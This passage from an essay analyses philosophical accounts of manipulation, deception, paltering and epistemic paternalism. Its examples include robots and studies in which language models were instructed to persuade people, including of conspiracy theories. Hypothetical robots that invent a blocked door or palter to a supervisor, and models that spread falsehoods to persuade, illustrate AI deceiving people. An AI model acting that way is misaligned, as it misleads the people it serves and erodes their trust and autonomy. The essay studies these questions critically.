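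Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose instead that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains why a robot that secretly exaggerates its path might seem manipulative even when it shows its real goal. The main counterexamples are open forms of manipulation, such as a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone without hiding the method or the aim. Influence can also be hidden but harmless. Hardly anyone would object to a teacher putting the easiest example first, even though this affects what pupils understand without their noticing.

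### Good reasons used as levers

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that you can manipulate someone even while giving them good reasons for a true belief. Suppose you plan to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To make it believable, you spend the time giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that she can check. Then you have to leave the country before you can tell the lie. Your friend has reasoned well throughout, and everything you told her was true. But if she later reads about the plan in your journal, she will reasonably conclude that you were manipulating her.

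Someone could object that the friend does hold one false belief, that you are honest. Gorin answers that she had good reason to trust you during those two months, since you did everything you could to help her believe the truth and never told the lie. But she probably also thought you were trustworthy in general, which was false. The case is therefore good evidence that true statements can be part of a manipulation, but weaker evidence that someone can be manipulated without believing anything false.

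In another of Gorin's cases, a man stands to inherit from his cousin, who believes in God and thinks life would be pointless if God did not exist. The man gives his cousin the most powerful arguments against God's existence, hoping that the cousin will kill himself, and he does. The cousin reflects carefully, and the argument that persuades him may be a good one. But the man chooses not to question his cousin's belief about what makes life worth living, and exploits it instead.

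Gorin argues that manipulators care whether a reason will work, not whether it is a good one, so they use good reasons when those are the most effective. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses a similar idea to define manipulation as careless influence. In a later version, the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals reasons for the other person to think, feel or act as the manipulator wishes. Klenk has since replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" suggests laziness and manipulators often plan with great care. A person who shares fake news to show which group they belong to may be indifferent in this sense without wanting anyone to believe a falsehood.

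This view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose one teacher wants her pupils to understand fractions and another wants only the bonus for good exam results. If clear explanations produce the best results, both may teach the same excellent lesson, yet on this view the second seems to be manipulating her class. A defender could point out that the second teacher would switch to tricks if the exam rewarded them. That is a good reason to trust her less, but her pupils do not seem to have been harmed so far.

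### False beliefs without falsehoods

"Deception" has so far meant intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that this definition is too broad. Suppose a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers wrongly conclude that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. Or a homeowner makes a house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. Cohen says the company and the homeowner have manipulated people into a false belief without deceiving them, because a colour or a smell is neither true nor false.

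For Cohen, deception gives a person false information, while misleading manipulation makes the person's judgement work badly, which even accurate statements can do. A doctor can give a patient so much correct detail that the patient misunderstands. If two shops charge the same prices, but one describes them as including a discount for cash and the other as including a surcharge for cards, customers will wrongly think the first shop is cheaper. Cohen counts Kant's man with the suitcase as a deceiver, however, because by packing in plain view he tells people, as clearly as if he had said it, that he is about to travel.

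Cohen also thinks that deception always counts morally against an act, while manipulation often doesn't. People smile to put others at ease and wait for a good moment to ask a favour, and ordinary life would be unbearable without such habits. This is a convincing argument that some manipulation is harmless, but it is a weaker defence of the homeowner, who uses the pine scent to get more than the market price, because a buyer who overpays loses the same amount whether a smell or a lie caused the mistake.

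Conversely, Cohen thinks a person can sometimes say false things for the sake of the truth. For example, an official who wrote the minutes of the British War Cabinet had to turn rambling, illogical discussions into clear ones and correct a general who often said "China" when he meant Russia. A word-for-word record would have misled its readers. Cohen allows such falsehoods only if the literal truth would leave people with a false overall picture and they care about that picture rather than the details. A robot that invents one blocked door to save time fails the first condition, since its teammate would have believed the full list of blockages.

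### Four acts and four tests

The accounts differ on whether some acts described in earlier sections are manipulative. In the table, the exaggerated path is the one that shows the robot's real goal, and the coarse test is the one the prosecutor chose. The table has no column for bypassing reason because none of the four acts does that. The verdicts come from applying each definition to cases that its author does not discuss.

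| Act | Leading astray | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Impaired judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving predictably | No | Perhaps, if the observer can't tell | No, it wants nothing from her beliefs | No |
| Exaggerating a path | No | Yes, unless she can easily find out | Depends on why it chose the path | No |
| Minimal explanation | Only if it deliberately omits something relevant | Only if the omission is hard to discover | Depends on whether it cares if her reasons are good | Only if brevity makes her misjudge |
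| Coarse test | Probably not | No, the judge knows everything | Yes | No |

The accounts differ most on the coarse test. The test leaves the judge better informed and hides nothing from her, so it counts as manipulation only on the indifference view. The prosecutor chose it because it would produce the most convictions, and would have chosen a less informative test if that had produced more.

The exaggerated path raises a subtler problem, because its planner earns a higher score for any movement that increases the observer's belief in the real goal, whether or not she has good grounds for the increase. A designer could satisfy the indifference view by also asking whether an observer who knew how the robot chose its path would still draw the same conclusion. In the earlier example of the robot that overshot its goal, she would draw the same conclusion with more confidence.

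### A more accurate belief and a worse choice

An example from an online forum shows that correcting someone's beliefs with true information can harm them. A person choosing between two options thinks the first returns 1 and the second returns 2, when they actually return 1/2 and 2/3. Both estimates are too high, but they are in the right order, so the person makes the right choice. An adviser can correct either estimate, both or neither. If the adviser corrects only the second, the person will compare 1 with 2/3 and choose the first option, which is worse.

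| Estimates corrected | Resulting estimates | Total squared error | Choice | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 2.03 | Second | 2/3 |
| First only | 1/2 and 2 | 1.78 | Second | 2/3 |
| Second only | 1 and 2/3 | 0.25 | First | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/2 and 2/3 | 0 | Second | 2/3 |

Correcting only the second estimate removes nearly 90% of the error, but it is the only correction that does harm, reducing the return by a quarter.

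In the original version, the chooser learns from observations instead of accepting a number. The initial beliefs are bell curves centred on 1 and 2, each with a variance of 1, and the adviser supplies many real observations of the second option. The original does not specify the variance of each observation, but if it is also 1, then after n observations averaging 2/3 the estimate for the second option is (2 + 2n/3)/(n + 1). After three observations this equals 1, the same as the estimate for the first option. After four it falls to 0.93, and the chooser switches to the first option, which is worse.

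The harm may not last if the person can choose repeatedly. Suppose the estimate for the second option has settled at 2/3. After three tries of the first option return an average of 1/2, its estimate drops to 0.625, and the person goes back to the second option, having lost 1/2 in total. But people can't recover this way from a decision they make only once, such as whether to have an operation.

The example was proposed as a case of manipulation when done on purpose, and most of the accounts can explain why. An adviser who earns a commission on the first option and corrects only the second estimate is deliberately leaving out relevant information. The adviser is also indifferent to whether the correction reveals a good reason to switch. Cohen's account explains the case less well, because the chooser's judgement works properly and the adviser says nothing false. The adviser would be deceiving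 the chooser if they implied that the other estimate was sound. An adviser who knew about only the second option would cause the same loss without manipulating anyone.

### Misleading with true statements

Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. Suppose the supervisor asks the robot whether the southern corridor is the quickest route, and the robot replies that it has gone that way every day this week. The reply is true, but it falsely suggests that the corridor is the quickest route. Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues surveyed business executives for *Artful Paltering* (2017), and more than half admitted to paltering in negotiations. In their experiments, paltering could win negotiators a better deal, but it damaged their reputation if the other side found out.

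People who paltered, or misled others with true statements, thought it was more ethical than lying, but their targets judged it about as harshly as a lie. Palterers seem to judge themselves by whether their words were true, while their targets seem to judge them by the impression they meant to give. Cohen sides with the targets. He argues that a literally true statement that normally conveys something false communicates a falsehood, so paltering is deception and not merely manipulation.

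These results are good evidence of how people react to a trick that leaves them with a false belief, but they don't show how people react when the trick leaves them with a true one.

### Improving people's beliefs without asking them

Alvin Goldman (1991) used the term "epistemic paternalism" for controlling what information people get, without leaving the decision to them, in order to make their beliefs more accurate. His main example is the law of evidence. Courts sometimes keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury because jurors may give them too much weight.

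Less evidence can lead to a more accurate belief, as a short calculation (not Goldman's) shows. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and learning about the defendant's past crimes should double the odds of guilt. A careful juror would move to 46%, but one who multiplied the odds by 10 would move to 81%. If jurors tend to make that mistake, not telling them about the past crimes leaves them at 30%, which is closer to 46% than 81% is.

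One objection is that this treats adults as unable to manage their own minds. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives the same two grounds for opposing manipulation, lies and coercive paternalism. All three fail to respect people's autonomy, and they let outsiders who may lack important information override the choices of people who know their own lives best. The second ground is weaker in court, where the judge usually knows more than the jurors about how such evidence misleads.

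Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence*, replies that people are often overconfident and can't be relied on to protect themselves from biases they don't notice. He would allow interference only if the evidence shows that it makes everyone affected better off in what they believe, and if the other relevant reasons don't count against it. The second condition matters for the considerate robot that closed the cupboard on the expired food. Even if this had made the person's beliefs more accurate, they might still have had a right to look in their own cupboard.

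A nudge steers people by changing how a choice appears, without removing any options. An epistemic nudge steers what they believe. In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink*, Neil Levy (2019) argues that many nudges give people reasons. For example, staff whose employer enrols them in a pension scheme by default can reasonably take this as a recommendation. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Thomas Grundmann (2021) argues that a nudge can lead someone to a justified belief or to knowledge even if it works through an automatic response rather than an argument.

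Both replies depend on who is doing the nudging. A default is evidence that an option is good only if the person who set it was trying to pick a good one, and a gullible person will respond to a bad default just as they would to a good one. Some defenders of nudges add that influence is unavoidable. For example, a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded underground train are bound to bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, the surgeon may have to choose an order, but still needs a good reason to choose the one that steers the patient.

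### Correcting beliefs in conversation with AI

Experiments with AI chatbots test how far someone can correct false beliefs just by giving reasons. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, which then argued against the theory over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

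In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. The effect largely disappeared when they told the model not to use facts and evidence. This suggests that people changed their minds because of the reasons they heard, which would count against a charge of manipulation.

But similar conversations can spread falsehoods. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. When told to argue for the theory, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs.

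Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people. Models were most persuasive when their messages contained many factual claims, but the training and instructions that most increased their persuasiveness also tended to make those claims less accurate.

These studies support Gorin's point about levers. A model whose only instruction is to persuade may give true reasons in one conversation and false ones in the next, depending on which side it has to argue. Someone who leaves the first conversation with a true belief was lucky that the model was told to argue the true side. Requiring accuracy helps considerably, but a model can still select true facts that mislead, as the adviser did with the two options. The studies mostly measured how far beliefs moved and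 whether claims were true, and didn't measure whether people had a fair picture of the evidence afterwards. Newer models have also since surpassed the ones they tested.

### Disclosure, consent and the chance to object

If hidden influence is the problem, telling people about it should help. In Alan Strudler's version of the hidden-influence view, manipulation is influence that works only because the person is unaware of it. An agent can test for this by asking whether its influence would still work if the observer knew exactly what it was doing. An exaggerated path would still work, but a decoy usually wouldn't. The adviser's correction wouldn't either, since anyone who heard "I have corrected only one of your estimates" would ask about the other.

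The test has two limits. First, the prosecutor's coarse test passes it, although the judge would prefer a better one. Second, nobody can disclose everything. Cohen points out that a company would have to explain the colour, size and name of its pills, the design of the box and the wording of the leaflet, which would confuse customers more than it helped them. It makes more sense to disclose the influences the person would be most likely to resist if they knew about them.

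Consent can make acceptable what would otherwise be wrong. People who sit down to play poker agree to let the others mislead them, and a student who asks for a hard lesson agrees to some confusion along the way. But agreeing to be influenced does not mean agreeing to every method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision may be right to do so, since he is supporting a choice she made freely, though an honest way to help would have been better. If she had asked him beforehand to do whatever it took, much of the remaining objection would disappear.

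A chance to object also helps, because it lets the other person add what the influencer left out. A judge who can order a second test and a supervisor who can question the robot are harder to steer than someone who only watches. An onlooker at a junction can't object, so a driver who wants to be fair to them has to get the message right the first time.

### Does the observer have a claim to be right?

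An observer might object even to an honest correction because they think the agent should have done what they expected. Whether the objection is reasonable depends on whether the observer was predicting what the agent would do or holding the agent to a norm. Basu notes in *The Ethics of Expectations* that a teacher can sensibly expect students to do the reading, in the normative sense, while believing that they won't.

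The onlooker predicts that the car will turn left, but a prediction alone gives them no claim to a left turn. The prediction was reasonable, however, because the driver's own indicator caused it, so they have a good claim to a warning and to enough time to act on it.

Basu is most concerned with heavier expectations, which express what people hope someone will become. Her opening example is her mother's sadness when Basu told her she was gay. People who hold such expectations build their own plans around them and can feel hurt when they aren't met, but the expectation can also wrong the person it is about. Basu suggests that an expectation of this kind is appropriate only if those who hold it could justify it to that person, who must be able to share its aim without losing their sense of who they are. Someone who keeps meeting an expectation that fails this test, to spare another person's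 feelings, is keeping up a false belief to their own detriment.

### Whether there is a line at all

Some writers doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between explaining and manipulating. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depending on whether they like it. It claims that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on tracing an action to somebody's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we treat Bob's will as the real cause. But every desire has earlier causes, and the better we understand them, the harder it becomes to say whose will was responsible.

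The essay considers several ways a designer could keep an AI system from manipulating people, and finds problems with all of them. Penalising every change in what people want would also penalise telling them plain facts. A system indifferent to what people end up believing would be a poor teacher, because a good teacher notices where a listener is confused and works out how to correct it. This last argument is persuasive, and it counts against the idea that trying to influence someone's beliefs is always manipulative.

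The argument from free will is weaker. Noggle asks whether the influencer is trying to lead someone away from what is true and relevant, and Klenk asks whether the influencer cares whether the method reveals reasons. Neither question requires the listener to have an uncaused will. A doctor who could predict exactly how a patient would react to each piece of news could still distinguish giving the patient the relevant facts from leaving some out.

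A more modest scepticism is easier to accept. Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so. He describes a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness, hiding the method and having effects the person doesn't want. Influence can have more or fewer of these, and no sharp boundary separates the manipulative kind from the rest. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, people can skip the definition and ask which feature of the influence bothers them and whether it is a real problem. With the exaggerated path, the concern is that the observer may not know about the exaggeration, and the robot's owner can tell her. With the minimal explanation, the concern is what the robot left out, and she can ask for the rest.
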